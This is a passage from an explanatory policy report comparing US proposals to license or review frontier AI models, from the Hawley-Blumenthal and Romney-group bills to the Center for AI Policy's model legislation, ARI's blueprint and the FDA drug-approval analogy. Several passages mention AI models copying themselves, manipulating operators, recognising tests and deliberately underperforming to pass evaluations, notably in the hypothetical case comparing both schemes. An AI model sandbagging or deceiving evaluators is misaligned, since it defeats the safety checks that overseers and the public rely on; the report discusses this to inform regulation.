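Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favors AI regulation, supported the bill. The group's president, Brad Carson, called it a serious attempt at "creating transparency, accountability, and guardrails" for the most advanced developers, according to MacKenzie's *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*. The bill would make developers more transparent to the government, but the public would learn less than the government would, because much of the testing would be classified and the bill does not require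 anyone to publish the results.

Hawley's bill would have the Energy Department develop options for Congress, including nationalization, in case superintelligence seemed likely to arise. The department would have no power to take over a model or a company. The libertarian magazine Reason gave the bill its most hostile reading, writing that Hawley wanted developers to submit their models to the department "for potential nationalization" before they could deploy them. That phrase is in the bill, but it refers only to the options for Congress. Companies still have some reason to worry about a program that collects their weights and studies nationalization at the same time.

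*Review* (2025), from the security legislation blog Chemical Facility Security News, says the bill gives the department no formal regulatory power. It still calls the plan "a de facto regulatory scheme" because companies would have to supply information or pay penalties, and it predicts that this would certainly grow into active regulation. The first point is right, but the prediction is too confident because Congress would have to pass another law before the department could refuse a model.

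The same review notes that the bill provides no new funding. By contrast, AGORA's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024) describes an earlier, now defunct bill that would have given the department $2.4 billion a year for five years to develop AI and evaluate its risks. Without new money, the Energy Department would have to take funds from its other work to pay for expert red teams and secure computers. A program that could not keep up with new models would either delay them or approve them without adequate scrutiny.

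Hawley and Blumenthal tried again to get a vote in September 2026, after AI agents had broken into public websites and other systems. They wrote to congressional leaders that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Hawley told Roll Call that the administration was already doing some testing informally and that he wanted to "put a little more process around it". Senate Majority Leader John Thune preferred a different AI bill he was writing with Amy Klobuchar. Blumenthal was still urging support for the Energy Department program at the hearing on September 30. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, although they could reintroduce it.

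### The narrower plan from Romney, Reed, Moran and King

The second group began with the disasters it wanted to prevent and limited its framework to four risks: biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear. On April 16, 2024, Romney and Moran, both Republicans, Reed, a Democrat, and King, an independent, wrote to the Senate's working group on AI. Their letter, which Senator King's office included in *King, Colleagues Unveil Bipartisan Framework to Identify, Minimize Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2024), also mentions disinformation, fraud, bias, privacy, elections and jobs, but leaves them to other legislation.

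They chose these four because of the possible scale of the harm. They conceded that a dedicated person could already find much of the dangerous information online, but worried that a model might gather it in one place for someone with no training. Another advantage of the short list, which the letter does not mention, is that a regulator allowed to consider only weapons and cyberattacks cannot lawfully delay a model because officials dislike its politics.

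AGORA's *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) reproduces the two-page plan that came with the letter. The plan would cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations that are either broadly capable and general-purpose or intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development. The senators expected only future models to qualify and wanted the compute threshold reviewed regularly.

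The controls would follow a model from the computer chips to its release.

Companies that sell or rent very large amounts of computing power for AI would report large deals to the oversight body and check who their customers are, especially foreign ones. The body would then learn of a big project even if the developer did not disclose it.

**Development.** A developer would notify the body before starting to train a covered model. The developer would also have to build in safeguards against the four risks and protect the model from leaks and theft.

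**Deployment.** The developer would need a license before release, and the evaluation could consider only the safeguards against the four risks. Licenses would be tiered. A low-risk model might be licensed for open release, in which anyone can download the weights, while a riskier one might be licensed only for vetted customers or limited public use.

The tiers are the best idea in the framework because they give the regulator options between banning a model and letting everyone have it. Anthropic later chose such an option on its own with Mythos Preview.

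The most detailed criticism came from people who wanted stricter rules. In comments to Romney's office, MIRI (2024), a California nonprofit that considers advanced AI a possible threat to human survival, called the framework "an excellent first step" but objected that it covered only misuse. A model may also cause harm when its user means well, for example by copying itself to another computer or manipulating its operators. MIRI wanted tests for such behavior to start during training, since it can occur before release.

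Its other main recommendation was for outside audits of both safety and security, so that companies would not be "grading their own homework". It also recommended letting the regulator lower the compute threshold as training became more efficient. It warned that further training can quickly and cheaply remove a model's learned refusals, so the government should judge an openly released model as if it had none. That would make the open tier much harder to reach, because a model would qualify only if it lacked the dangerous skills altogether.

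### Four possible homes for the regulator

Unlike Blumenthal and Hawley, the four senators named options for where to house the regulator. They gave a short argument for each of the four options and no arguments against any of them.

An interagency body would resemble the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), in which officials from several departments review foreign purchases of American companies for security risks. No single department has experts on biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats, but a committee could draw on experts from several departments. Its members would still work for their own departments, however, and a dispute between two departments could delay a decision that neither was clearly responsible for. Reviewing AI models, unlike reviewing business deals, would also require laboratories and engineers, which a committee does not have.

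The senators cited two Commerce Department agencies as reasons to put oversight there: the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops ways to measure and test technology, and the Bureau of Industry and Security. The bureau has experience with export licenses and could supply much of what the institute lacks. Representative Lori Trahan, who has her own frontier AI bill, argued in September 2026 that Commerce would keep AI safety "out in the open where the public can see it" and outside the national security agencies, Roll Call reported. The main objection is still that the department has a duty to promote American industry, which would put its secretary under pressure to approve the products of the country's most valuable companies.

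The Energy Department is the best equipped of the existing departments to test a model for weapons risks because it has powerful computers, the national laboratories and long experience with nuclear secrets. But Trahan's argument about openness counts against it, and so does its interest in building AI. If Congress had passed the Department of Energy AI Act, the department would have spent billions on developing the technology while also judging its dangers. Congress faced the same conflict with the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power. In 1974 it abolished that agency and gave reactor regulation to a separate commission and the other work to a predecessor of the Energy Department.

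The senators argued for a new agency because the risks "do not fit neatly within existing agency jurisdictions". A new agency would have one mission and no older industry to please. It would also take the longest to set up, an objection IBM raised in 2023, and since *Trump v. Slaughter* it would probably gain little extra independence from the president in return.

### The Preserving American Dominance in AI Act of 2024

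The four senators chose the Commerce option and, with Maggie Hassan, a Democrat from New Hampshire, introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* on December 19. The bill would create an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, led by a Senate-confirmed under secretary with national security experience. It also borrows from the interagency option by requiring eight agencies, including the National Security Agency, to each lend the office at least one employee for a year or more.

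The office could hire up to 50 people outside the normal civil service rules and pay scales. The bill authorizes $50 million for its work, which Congress would still have to appropriate separately.

The bill added radiological weapons to the list of risks and kept the model threshold at 10^26 operations. Owners of the largest data centers would have to report the facilities' locations. The cutoff is a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, a speed at which a data center would pass the model threshold in under 12 days. Cloud companies and sellers of advanced chips would have to check their foreign customers. The bill dropped the framework's requirement to announce training runs in advance.

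The release process would work as follows:

1. The office designs a test that compares what a person could do with the model to what the same person could do without any frontier model.
2. The developer runs the test itself and sends in the results. Senator Hassan's office's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks* calls this a "take-home test".
3. The under secretary may open a review, which has to end within 90 days of the office's accepting the developer's notice.
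4. If the safeguards are inadequate, the under secretary may prohibit deployment and must explain why.
5. The developer can ask for a second review and can appeal to the secretary of commerce, each with its own limit of 90 days.

A developer that lost the first review and then used both remedies in turn could spend about nine months on the process. By then, its competitors might have released a better model.

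The framework had required a license for every covered model, but under the bill a model is lawful unless the office prohibits it. The sponsors described this as a "presumption of approval". A company could apparently release its model during the review, because the bill forbids deploying a model only after the office has prohibited it. The secretary could prevent this with regulations on timing, but would not have to. The bill also drops the framework's tiers, so it gives the office no express power to restrict a model to vetted customers.

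This is still a stronger power than the one in Anthropic's draft of October 2026, because the office could act without going to court and the danger would not have to be imminent. Anyone who knowingly deployed a prohibited model could go to prison for up to 10 years. The prison term matters because the civil fine is capped at $1 million a day, which is the minimum in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. A full year of fines at the cap would cost a company with $20 billion in annual revenue less than 2 percent of that revenue.

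Groups that favored AI regulation welcomed the bill. The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* calls it the first federal bill to provide robust oversight of frontier systems. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks* quotes Carson calling it a "bipartisan launchpad for action next Congress". MIRI's objections to the framework mostly apply to the bill too. The office can require tests only for the listed risks. The take-home test comes close to the self-grading that MIRI had warned against, although the under secretary can demand more material during a review.

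The bill had almost no chance of passing. It was introduced about two weeks before that Congress ended, and Romney, who had not sought reelection, left the Senate. AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) lists the bill as defunct.

### One model under both schemes

Suppose a company trains a general-purpose model with 3 × 10^26 operations and plans to let anyone download the weights. The model is very good at breaking into computer networks. It also sometimes detects that it is being tested and deliberately does badly.

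| Proposal | Before release | Response to the hacking skill | Response to the deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal-Hawley framework, 2023 | The company registers and maintains four safety programs | Unclear, because there are no stated grounds for refusing a license | Unclear for the same reason |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill, 2025 | The company takes part in the Energy Department's program | A report to the company, which may still release the model | The same report, since scheming is on the list of incidents |
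| Romney group's framework, 2024 | The company gives notice before training and applies for a license | Possibly a license for vetted customers only | None, unless it weakens the safeguards against the four risks |
| Romney group's bill, 2024 | The company tests the model and sends in the results | A possible review and prohibition | None; the office may not require a test for it |

The Energy Department would be looking for both problems, but it could not prevent the release, and nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. The Commerce office could prevent the release if it learned about the hacking skill. But it would rely mainly on the company's test, which a model could pass by doing badly on purpose, and the under secretary would then have little reason to open a review. Leaving deception off the list of risks therefore weakens the check that both groups of senators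 wanted on cyberattacks.

A facial recognition program trained with a tiny fraction of 10^26 operations would fall outside both bills and the 2024 framework, but Blumenthal and Hawley's original one-page framework would have covered it.

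## The Frontier AI Systems Administration in model legislation

The Center for AI Policy, a small Washington advocacy group that closed in 2025, wrote the most detailed bill for a new AI agency. The 2024 draft would have created a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration with the power to decide whether a company could train, keep or release one of the most capable models. In 2025 the Center rewrote the bill to rely more on private auditors. Congress enacted neither version. In August 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published a blueprint that addresses many of the same issues without requiring permits.

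### The draft bill and the Gladstone plan

Model legislation is a complete bill that an outside group writes and offers to any legislator willing to introduce it. The Center for AI Policy posted its Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act on March 11, 2024, when the main Senate plan for licensing AI was still a one-page proposal by Senators Blumenthal and Hawley. The Center formally announced the bill a month later in *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), where executive director Jason Green-Lowe argued that private companies lack the incentives to deal fully with the risk from advanced AI.

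The draft was linked to the executive branch through a 284-page action plan on advanced AI, which the State Department had commissioned from a company called Gladstone AI. Gladstone contacted more than 45 government offices, nonprofits and AI labs for the plan. The Center for AI Policy's *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024), the web page that introduced the bill, states that the bill corresponds to the plan's "Line of Effort 4", which covers putting safeguards into law. The Center added that it did not agree with everything in the plan. Paying for a study does not mean endorsing it, so the link is weak evidence that anyone in the administration wanted a licensing agency.

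### Leadership and staff

The president would nominate the administrator and the Senate would confirm them. In *RTFB*, a section-by-section review of the bill, the blogger thezvi found unusually strict rules on conflicts of interest. Senior officials could not own AI stocks or have worked at a frontier lab in the previous three years, and they could not lobby for three years after leaving. The 2023 Senate framework covered conflicts of interest in one sentence.

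To attract staff, the agency could hire faster than the civil service normally does and pay 150 percent of base pay in many positions. Permit applicants would pay fees, with exemptions for research, open-source projects and simple applications. The bill did not set the fee amounts.

### Four levels of concern

The bill sorted AI systems by how much danger they might pose, with duties that grew at each level.

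| Level of concern | Initial test | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| Low | The final training run used fewer than 10^24 operations | None |
| Medium | At least 10^24 operations, without meeting the test for a higher level | Register the training plan in advance, test every month, and stop and report if the system scores 80 percent on any of certain benchmarks |
| High | A capability that could pose a major security risk, or capabilities at or very near the frontier | Obtain permits |
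| Extremely high | The agency would write a definition within 12 months | The agency would set conditions for deployment within 30 months |

The 10^24 threshold is a hundredth of the one in both groups of senators' later plans, and thezvi thought it too low. But crossing it would only have required registration and testing. The permits depended on what a system could do, which is closer to the test Altman had preferred in 2023. A capability test would catch a dangerous model trained with little compute, but it would also give developers a reason to make their models do badly on the benchmarks. The bill made such sabotage a misdemeanor, and thezvi argued that it should be a felony.

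The administrator would have to review the thresholds for high concern by September 1 each year and fix any that were inadequate. As thezvi noted, the bill did not require the administrator to drop thresholds that were no longer necessary.

For the top level, the agency would consider whether the developer had mathematical proof that the system was robustly aligned, meaning it would reliably act as intended. It would also consider whether the system was inherently unable to help with weapons of mass destruction or copy itself. Thezvi doubted that any system this capable could pass. The top level was therefore close to a ban, and Congress would let the agency decide which models fell under that level.

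### What a permit application had to show

A high-concern system would need four kinds of permit, each narrow in scope. A company that substantially changed its hardware, model or user base would have to reapply.

| Permit | What it covered | What the applicant had to address |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | A specific collection of equipment | Checks on customers' identities, cybersecurity and physical theft |
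| Training | One system with the features declared in advance | The highest intended capabilities and why they were safe, a theory of how capabilities would develop, a computing budget, and protection against the model's escape |
| Model weights | One set of weights | Who would have access, how to prevent theft, and how dangerous the weights were |
| Deployment | The final version, for specified users | Evidence of alignment, a way to monitor the system and shut it down, and the risks of weapons, hacking and self-replication |

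The agency would score each application against published criteria. It could require outside audits, simulated attacks on the company's systems, limits on computing power, or liability insurance. Existing systems would be exempt. Specialized products such as weather forecasting and fraud detection could use a form under two pages long. The list of such products also included image generators, and thezvi objected that a system's stated purpose is a poor guide to what it can do.

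The score also depended on the applicant's reputation, resources and record of forecasting capabilities. Some discretion is hard to avoid, because a company can satisfy every written rule and still be reckless. But thezvi pointed out that this discretion would let officials refuse newcomers or companies they disliked, even if those companies had followed all the rules. A president could also dismiss an administrator who approved a disfavored company's model.

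### One company's application

Suppose a company wants to build a new data center, train a general-purpose model more capable than any on the market, and sell access to the public. Under the 2024 bill, the company would proceed roughly as follows.

1. It applies for a hardware permit, with its plans for keeping out thieves and hackers.
2. It applies for a training permit and forecasts what the model will be able to do. The agency draws three judges at random from a group that the administrator has appointed. With help from private technical evaluators, they have 60 days to approve the application, attach conditions, ask for revisions or refuse.
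3. Halfway through training, the model turns out to be much better at finding software flaws than the company predicted. The company follows the plan in its application for such surprises, which may include stopping the run, and informs the government.
4. It gets a permit to possess the finished weights.
5. It applies for a deployment permit for the general public. If the judges refuse, it can go to a permanent appeals board, which may consider the case afresh, and then to court.
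6. Some months later it has a substantially improved version, and applies again.

If the company waited for each decision before filing the next application, four 60-day reviews would take about eight months. It could save time by filing the hardware and training applications together, but the deployment panel would need evidence from an existing model. The bill allowed for the possibility that the agency would lack the capacity to meet the 60-day limit.

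According to thezvi, the bill's appeals were designed for the wrong kind of mistake. Criminal courts give defendants several chances because the worst error is convicting an innocent person. The bill gave companies several chances, even though the worst error in this case would be approving a dangerous model. Jules Robins, a reader quoted by thezvi, pointed out a partial remedy in the bill, which would give a second official inside the agency legal standing to challenge an administrator who was not cautious enough.

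### Chips, lawsuits and prison terms

The agency would also track high-performance AI hardware to detect large projects whose owners had not applied. Tracking works only while frontier training needs large, visible collections of chips. Robins worried that developers might learn to spread the work over many ordinary computers. Thezvi expected this approach to remain too inefficient to train dangerous models for some time.

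AI developers would owe the public a duty of care, and both the government and private citizens could sue. Liability would be strict, so an injured person would not have to prove carelessness, although the bill would excuse some good-faith errors. Liability would also be "joint and several," so if a developer and a business customer caused harm together, the victim could collect the full amount from either. A developer could not argue in its defense that nobody could have foreseen the model's misbehavior.

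The most serious crimes carried 10 to 25 years in prison. They included training a model after the agency had refused a permit and knowingly breaking a permit's conditions. Using or improving a frontier model without ever applying for a permit was a misdemeanor, with a maximum of six months to a year. A developer that expected a refusal would therefore have been safer not applying, which is a drafting error in a system that depends on applications.

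### Emergency powers

The president could declare an emergency of up to a year over an AI-related risk to national security, and only Congress could extend it. During the emergency, the government could suspend permits, seize model weights, restrict access to hardware, or halt frontier AI work altogether. It could also take any other action consistent with the statute that the administrator considered necessary to prevent an imminent major security risk.

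The agency could apparently use its emergency powers before the president approved them. In *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine*, Green-Lowe answered a critic who had said the powers would last six months. He wrote that they would lapse after two months without the president's approval.

Even two months is a long time for a company whose only product is off the market, and a year would be enough for its competitors abroad to overtake it. Green-Lowe's best argument for the powers, made in May 2025, is that without a lawful plan the government would have to improvise, and might hesitate too long in a real emergency or overreact to a marginal threat by nationalizing all advanced AI. In June 2026 the Commerce Department had to use export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market, which partly supports him. But his argument justifies having a procedure, not giving it such a long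 time limit or an open-ended final clause.

### Objections to the 2024 bill

Neil Chilson, who headed AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a group skeptical of regulation, called the bill "the most authoritarian piece of tech legislation" of his career. He objected mainly to the section on writing rules. A major federal rule normally waits 60 days so that Congress can review it, but the administrator could skip the wait by finding that delay would endanger security. If Congress then struck down the rule, the agency could issue it again after changing one important threshold by 20 percent. For example, it could replace a rejected limit of 10^25 operations with 1.2 × 10^25, a trivial difference between models. Thezvi, who favored the bill overall, agreed with Chilson that this provision should be removed.

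The bill also required courts to interpret the agency's authority broadly. This was a response to the major questions doctrine, under which the Supreme Court rejects an agency's claim to a very important power unless Congress has clearly granted it. Chilson saw the passage as a way around the courts. The passage is easier to defend than the 20 percent rule, because the doctrine itself requires a clear grant from Congress. Another provision forbade courts to set aside a stricter definition unless there was clear and convincing evidence that doing so was safe or that the agency had exceeded its authority.

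Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the permits an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint". A prior restraint is a government ban on speech before publication, which American courts rarely allow. The objection assumes that a model counts as speech, so it is more persuasive when applied to a researcher who wants to publish weights than to a company that wants to run a data center.

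Publishing weights was also the hardest case for the bill in practice. A developer that lets anyone download a model cannot trace its users, monitor it, shut it down, or stop others from removing its safeguards. Thezvi concluded that an open model would fail five of the bill's eight criteria for deployment. The drafters had tried to avoid that result by requiring judges to weigh the benefits of open development as well as the difficulty of recalling a dangerous model, and by ruling out automatic refusals. Thezvi thought this could not work and that open weights should be illegal at the high-concern level. Most developers of open models would have been well below that level, but those near the frontier would have had little reason to expect a permit.

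Green-Lowe described the rules as narrowly targeted. That description fits the permits, which would have applied to a handful of companies, but it fits the agency's powers over those companies less well. An experienced political campaigner who read the bill for thezvi found it professionally drafted but thought creating a new agency was a serious mistake, because an existing one could start sooner and already knew how to enforce rules.

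### The 2025 version

The Center for AI Policy (2025) released a new version, the Responsible AI Act, on April 29, 2025, when Republicans controlled the White House and both chambers of Congress. It exempted developers that spent less than $1 billion on training, as well as systems with narrow uses. A developer of a covered model would need independent auditors to certify that its safeguards were adequate to prevent a catastrophe. The agency, now called the Frontier AI Administration, would review the audit and could demand more safeguards before issuing a deployment permit.

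Green-Lowe explained the change by calling the new scheme "more Republican-friendly" because it relied more on private auditors and less on bureaucracy and administrative law. He had also found that congressional staff lost interest immediately if he proposed banning or pausing research on superintelligence, but would invite him back to discuss mandatory audits.

He argued on the merits that an auditor could insist on proper access if an unfavorable report could lead the government to block a release. Companies that hire outside evaluators voluntarily can limit what the evaluators see, and most evaluations cover a preview version of the model, often in a rush. But the auditor's leverage would come from the government's veto, which both versions had. Private auditors also have a conflict of interest if the developer chooses and pays them, and a small agency might struggle to notice a lenient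 audit.

The new version was milder in other ways:

- Private plaintiffs could sue under its liability rules only if they had suffered at least $1 billion in tangible damage from an AI disaster.
- Wholesalers would report to the government if they sold at least 100 specialized AI chips in a quarter, and the largest data centers would have to meet minimum security standards.
- The government would compensate innocent parties who lost money because of its emergency measures.

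The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2025) describes the bill as "relatively ambitious" by the standards of Congress but also something like the minimum needed to protect humanity. The Center published a separate cost estimate with it. An agency with 200 employees who cost $300,000 each per year would spend $60 million a year on staff, though this is a rough illustration and not the Center's figure. The Romney group's bill authorized $50 million for its Commerce Department office. Private audits would reduce the number of testers the government had to employ, but it would still need people who could judge the quality of the audits.

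### The end of the Center

The Center was almost out of money when it released the new bill. Green-Lowe wrote in May 2025 that it needed about $1.6 million a year and had $150,000 left, after several large donors declined to support it. He reported that Meta had spent $24 million on lobbying in 2024, 15 times the Center's annual budget. Within weeks, Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported that the Center had shut down for lack of funding.

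In *And the need for more AIS advocacy work* (September 2025), a former employee blames donors for preferring research to lobbying, and the Center for hiring too quickly and lacking technical expertise. The Center had held 406 meetings with congressional staff in two years. Three offices accepted its edits to their bills, including one edit that gave a safety office more power, but none of those bills passed.

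These meetings may have made the idea of an AI regulator more familiar, but the author conceded that nobody really knows what they achieved. The author also knew of no other advocacy group still drafting a law on this scale.

### The ARI blueprint of August 2026

Eleven months later, ARI, which had supported the Hawley-Blumenthal bill and welcomed the Romney group's, published its own plan. Green-Lowe had warned in 2025 that companies would break voluntary safety promises, and he reported that OpenAI had already broken its promise to devote 20 percent of its computing power to safety research. According to ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, each of the three leading developers had walked back or worked around its own safety commitments in the previous two years.

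ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* would cover developers that have trained or started training a model with at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. It divides the government's work into standards, assurance and transparency. Congress could assign all three to one department or divide them among several, so the plan does not require a new agency.

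Each developer would publish a safety framework explaining how it tests for danger and at what point it would respond. The framework would have to cover five areas: weapons such as biological and nuclear ones, cyberattacks, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation, and loss of control. Several states already require such documents, but a federal regulator would also set a minimum for what they must contain. It could raise the required level of safety over time but never lower it.

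**Assurance.** Government examiners would check whether a developer was following its framework and whether the framework was good enough. Private verifiers could never judge the framework itself, but they could help check compliance once the government had certified that enough competent verifiers existed. In the final phase, the developer would choose one verifier for each area of risk and the government would assign another. Developers would pay the verifiers through a fund that the regulator controlled, and no verifier could get more than a set share of its revenue from one developer. These rules address the risk of auditors going easy on developers much better than the measures described in the Center's public summaries of its 2025 bill.

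**Transparency.** Developers would report to the government every quarter on how much of their AI research they had automated, and again within four business days of any major change. Most of the reported information would be confidential. The Center had wanted to monitor chips, which show how much computing power a company has. These reports would instead show how fast its AI was improving itself.

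The blueprint's rules would also cover models that a company uses only internally. The whole system would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it, and states could still pass stricter laws.

ARI's emergency power is also far narrower than the one in the 2024 bill. A senior official could halt the development or use of a model immediately, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of severe harm that was present or imminent. Anthropic's bill of October 2026 has a similar limit.

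ARI's blueprint would require developers to write conditions for stopping into their own frameworks. It suggests that a developer should halt whenever the adequacy of a safeguard is in dispute, but sets no deadline for resolving the dispute. If examiners could start such a dispute themselves, they could delay a release for longer than the 60 days the Center's judges would have had to decide on a permit.

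## Approval before release: the Food and Drug Administration as a model

The permit system in the Center for AI Policy's model bill resembles the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) power over medicines, which dates from 1938. A company may not sell a new drug in the United States until it has supplied evidence that satisfies the agency. Supporters and opponents alike commonly call applying this rule to AI models "an FDA for AI." The comparison is strongest on incentives, because requiring approval gives companies a reason to study their own products, and weakest on testing, because a general-purpose model lacks a drug's fixed formula and stated use.

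### How the FDA approves a drug

Congress created the approval power after a mass poisoning. In 1937 a Tennessee company sold an antibacterial medicine dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poison found in antifreeze, without testing it for toxicity. Andrew Tutt's *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), a law review article that proposed a similar agency for software, recounts that more than 100 people died, most of them children, before officials could find and destroy the remaining medicine. A 1938 law then required companies to show that new drugs were safe. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly abroad, Congress also required proof that new drugs worked.

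Today a company first tests a drug in the laboratory and on animals. It then applies to test the drug on people, and the FDA requires the application to include the animal results and toxicity data. Reviewers have 30 days to examine it, according to Biotility's *Drug development overview*, a University of Florida training page. If they raise no objection in that time, the trials can begin.

Trials usually run in three phases. Phase 1 involves fewer than 100 people for several months and looks for a safe dose. Phase 2 involves up to several hundred people who have the disease, lasts up to two years, and tests whether the drug works. Phase 3 involves up to 3,000 people for one to four years and can reveal less common side effects. These ranges come from the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), a British study of what AI regulators could learn from the FDA. Before a trial starts,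 the company and the agency agree on an endpoint, the result that will count as success. The endpoint might be survival after five years, or a substitute that can be measured sooner, such as a smaller tumor.

Only about 10 to 20 percent of drugs that enter human trials eventually win approval, according to the software vendor IntuitionLabs. The FDA says about 25 to 30 percent move on from phase 3. IntuitionLabs counts 50 novel drugs approved in 2024 and 46 in 2025.

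A company whose trials succeed submits its data for review. FDA staff have 60 days to decide whether the application is complete enough to consider, and then aim to rule on it within 10 months, or six for a priority drug. The average wait has ranged from under 10 months for cancer drugs to more than 31 for pain and anesthesia drugs. If the agency misses its target, the drug stays off the market. OpenAI's 2026 blueprint would instead let a developer release its model if understaffed government testers ran late.

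Drug companies pay for much of this work. In the fiscal year that began in October 2026, an application with clinical data costs $4,600,753 and the annual program fee for approved drugs is $416,857, according to the FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*. *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*, from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, puts the year's base revenue from these fees at about $1.5 billion before adjustments. Application fees supply 20 percent of the revenue and program fees the other 80 percent, according to a notice in the Federal Register. Most of the money therefore comes from companies with drugs already on sale, so the agency's income does not depend heavily on how many applications arrive in a given year.

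Oversight continues after approval. Doctors, insurers and manufacturers report bad reactions, and the FDA searches electronic health records for patterns that individual doctors would miss. It can also seek a recall. *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), a study by the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the large technology companies, finds that the agency's power drops significantly once a drug is on the market. The company needs nothing further from the FDA for that product, although it will usually need approval for the next one.

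### Where a frontier model stops resembling a drug

Each stage has a rough equivalent for a frontier model.

| FDA stage | Nearest equivalent | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Animal tests and permission for human trials | Tests inside the company before outsiders use the model | Thieves could copy the model, or staff could misuse it, before any trial begins |
| Phase 1 | Access for a small group of vetted testers | A few testers may miss skills that a determined criminal would find |
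| Phases 2 and 3 | Release to larger groups of customers | The regulator and developer have no agreed endpoint |
| Application and review | A file of test results and safeguards | The model has no fixed use against which to weigh its risks |
| Monitoring and recall | Incident reports, updates and withdrawal | The product keeps changing, and nobody can recall public weights |

The missing endpoint is the most basic problem. In a cancer trial, researchers can count how many patients are alive after five years. A regulator can measure how much a model helps someone who is trying to make a pathogen, but it would still have to decide how much help is too much, and set similar limits for cyberattacks and loss of control. Unlike drugs, some models can also recognize a test and behave differently during it.

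Sample size is another difficulty. If 3,000 volunteers take a drug and none has a particular reaction, statisticians can be 95 percent confident that it affects fewer than about 1 in 1,000 patients. That limit is useful because a drug's side effects harm one patient at a time. But a model may have hundreds of millions of users, and one of them could use it to start an epidemic. An ordinary trial would almost certainly not include that person, so testers have to imitate such a user, which is called red-teaming. The AI Now Institute objects that companies usually choose the methods and measures for red-teaming themselves.

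The FDA approves a drug for a stated use and weighs its risks against its benefits for that use. A toxic drug may be acceptable for a deadly cancer but not for a headache. A general-purpose model may help one customer write software and another plan a fraud, and its developer rarely makes a specific claim that a regulator could check. A regulator could test only for a short list of catastrophic risks, as in the Romney group's plan. That would be much easier, but the regulator would no longer weigh the product's risks against its benefits, as the FDA does.

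A pill also stays the same after approval, whereas developers often adjust a model, connect it to new tools or train it further. The FDA has already dealt with this problem in medical software. It had approved more than 800 AI-enabled devices by May 2024, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving frontier models. A developer of such software can agree on a plan for future changes with the FDA when it applies, and then make them without a new approval. This works for a program that reads one kind of scan because the developer can predict most updates. It would work less well for a frontier model, since extra training can produce unplanned skills.

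The last difference is the most serious. In 1937 officials could find and destroy the remaining medicine, but nobody can do that with a model once its weights are public. A model that customers reach only through the company's servers is closer to a drug, because the company can withdraw it in minutes. The case for approval before release is therefore much stronger for open models than for closed ones.

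### Three ways of borrowing from the FDA

Tutt wrote in 2017, when AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, was among the most impressive AI systems. He was a Justice Department lawyer, but the article gave only his personal views. He sorted algorithms into five types, from fixed lists of instructions to systems that can improve themselves, and expected the vast majority to receive no federal scrutiny. For the rest, the agency could set standards or require disclosure, and some would need its approval before deployment. The agency could attach conditions to its approval, such as allowing a driving program only on highways, and punish a company that used the program elsewhere.

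Tutt's sample standards show how well this approach works when a product has one job. One would require 95 percent confidence that a self-driving car is involved in fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles, a figure based on human driving in 2012. Meeting that standard would take about 265 million miles of driving even if the car had no fatal accidents. Tutt also gave sample standards for stock trading and for screening job applicants, but none for his two most advanced types, which are the closest to frontier models.

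Tutt wanted a single agency because the same algorithm might one day drive a car and fly an airplane. He admired the design of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which had one director whom the president could not fire at will. The Supreme Court struck down that protection in 2020, so Congress could no longer copy that part of the design.

The Ada Lovelace Institute applied the comparison to foundation models, the general-purpose models that other companies build on. It interviewed 20 experts and concluded that these models are at least as complex and novel as the FDA's riskiest class of medical devices, and that their risks could be as severe. Under its plan, a developer would notify the regulator before a large training run and document its data. Just before wide release, the developer would need approval, based on evidence from outside audits and perhaps a small trial in realistic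 conditions. High-risk uses, such as medicine, would need a second approval. The developer would have to restrict or retire a model that turned out to be harmful.

The institute admitted that nobody yet knew what evidence the regulator should require for approval. It proposed starting with light approval requirements and strict transparency, then tightening the approval requirements as the regulator learned. This is realistic about the science, but the first models submitted would face the weakest review, and a company might reasonably complain if the rules changed while it was preparing its application.

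The AI Now Institute convened experts in 2023 and took no position on whether the country needs a new agency. It concluded that FDA methods suit finished applications much better than the general models underneath, because nobody can list in advance everything such a model might do. For the models, it suggested that the rules banks follow to protect the whole financial system might be a better guide, along with a duty to document training data. It also wanted regulators to ask whether AI products work, since a hospital that buys a useless diagnostic program wastes money even if the program is harmless.

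The two institutes disagree about where the main approval requirement should apply, and the best place depends on the harm. A hiring program's bias depends heavily on how an employer uses it, so reviewing the underlying model would miss much of the problem. But a model that can break into computer networks has that ability before it leaves the developer, and every product built on it may inherit the ability. By the time anyone reviewed those products, the model would already have spread. For the catastrophic risks that dominate the Senate plans, the Ada Lovelace Institute has the better argument.

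The Ada Lovelace Institute recommends an approval gate outright. *Certified Safe* more cautiously calls for serious consideration of approval regulation for frontier models, and recommends several preparations for governments to pursue before they apply it.

### Why the burden of proof matters

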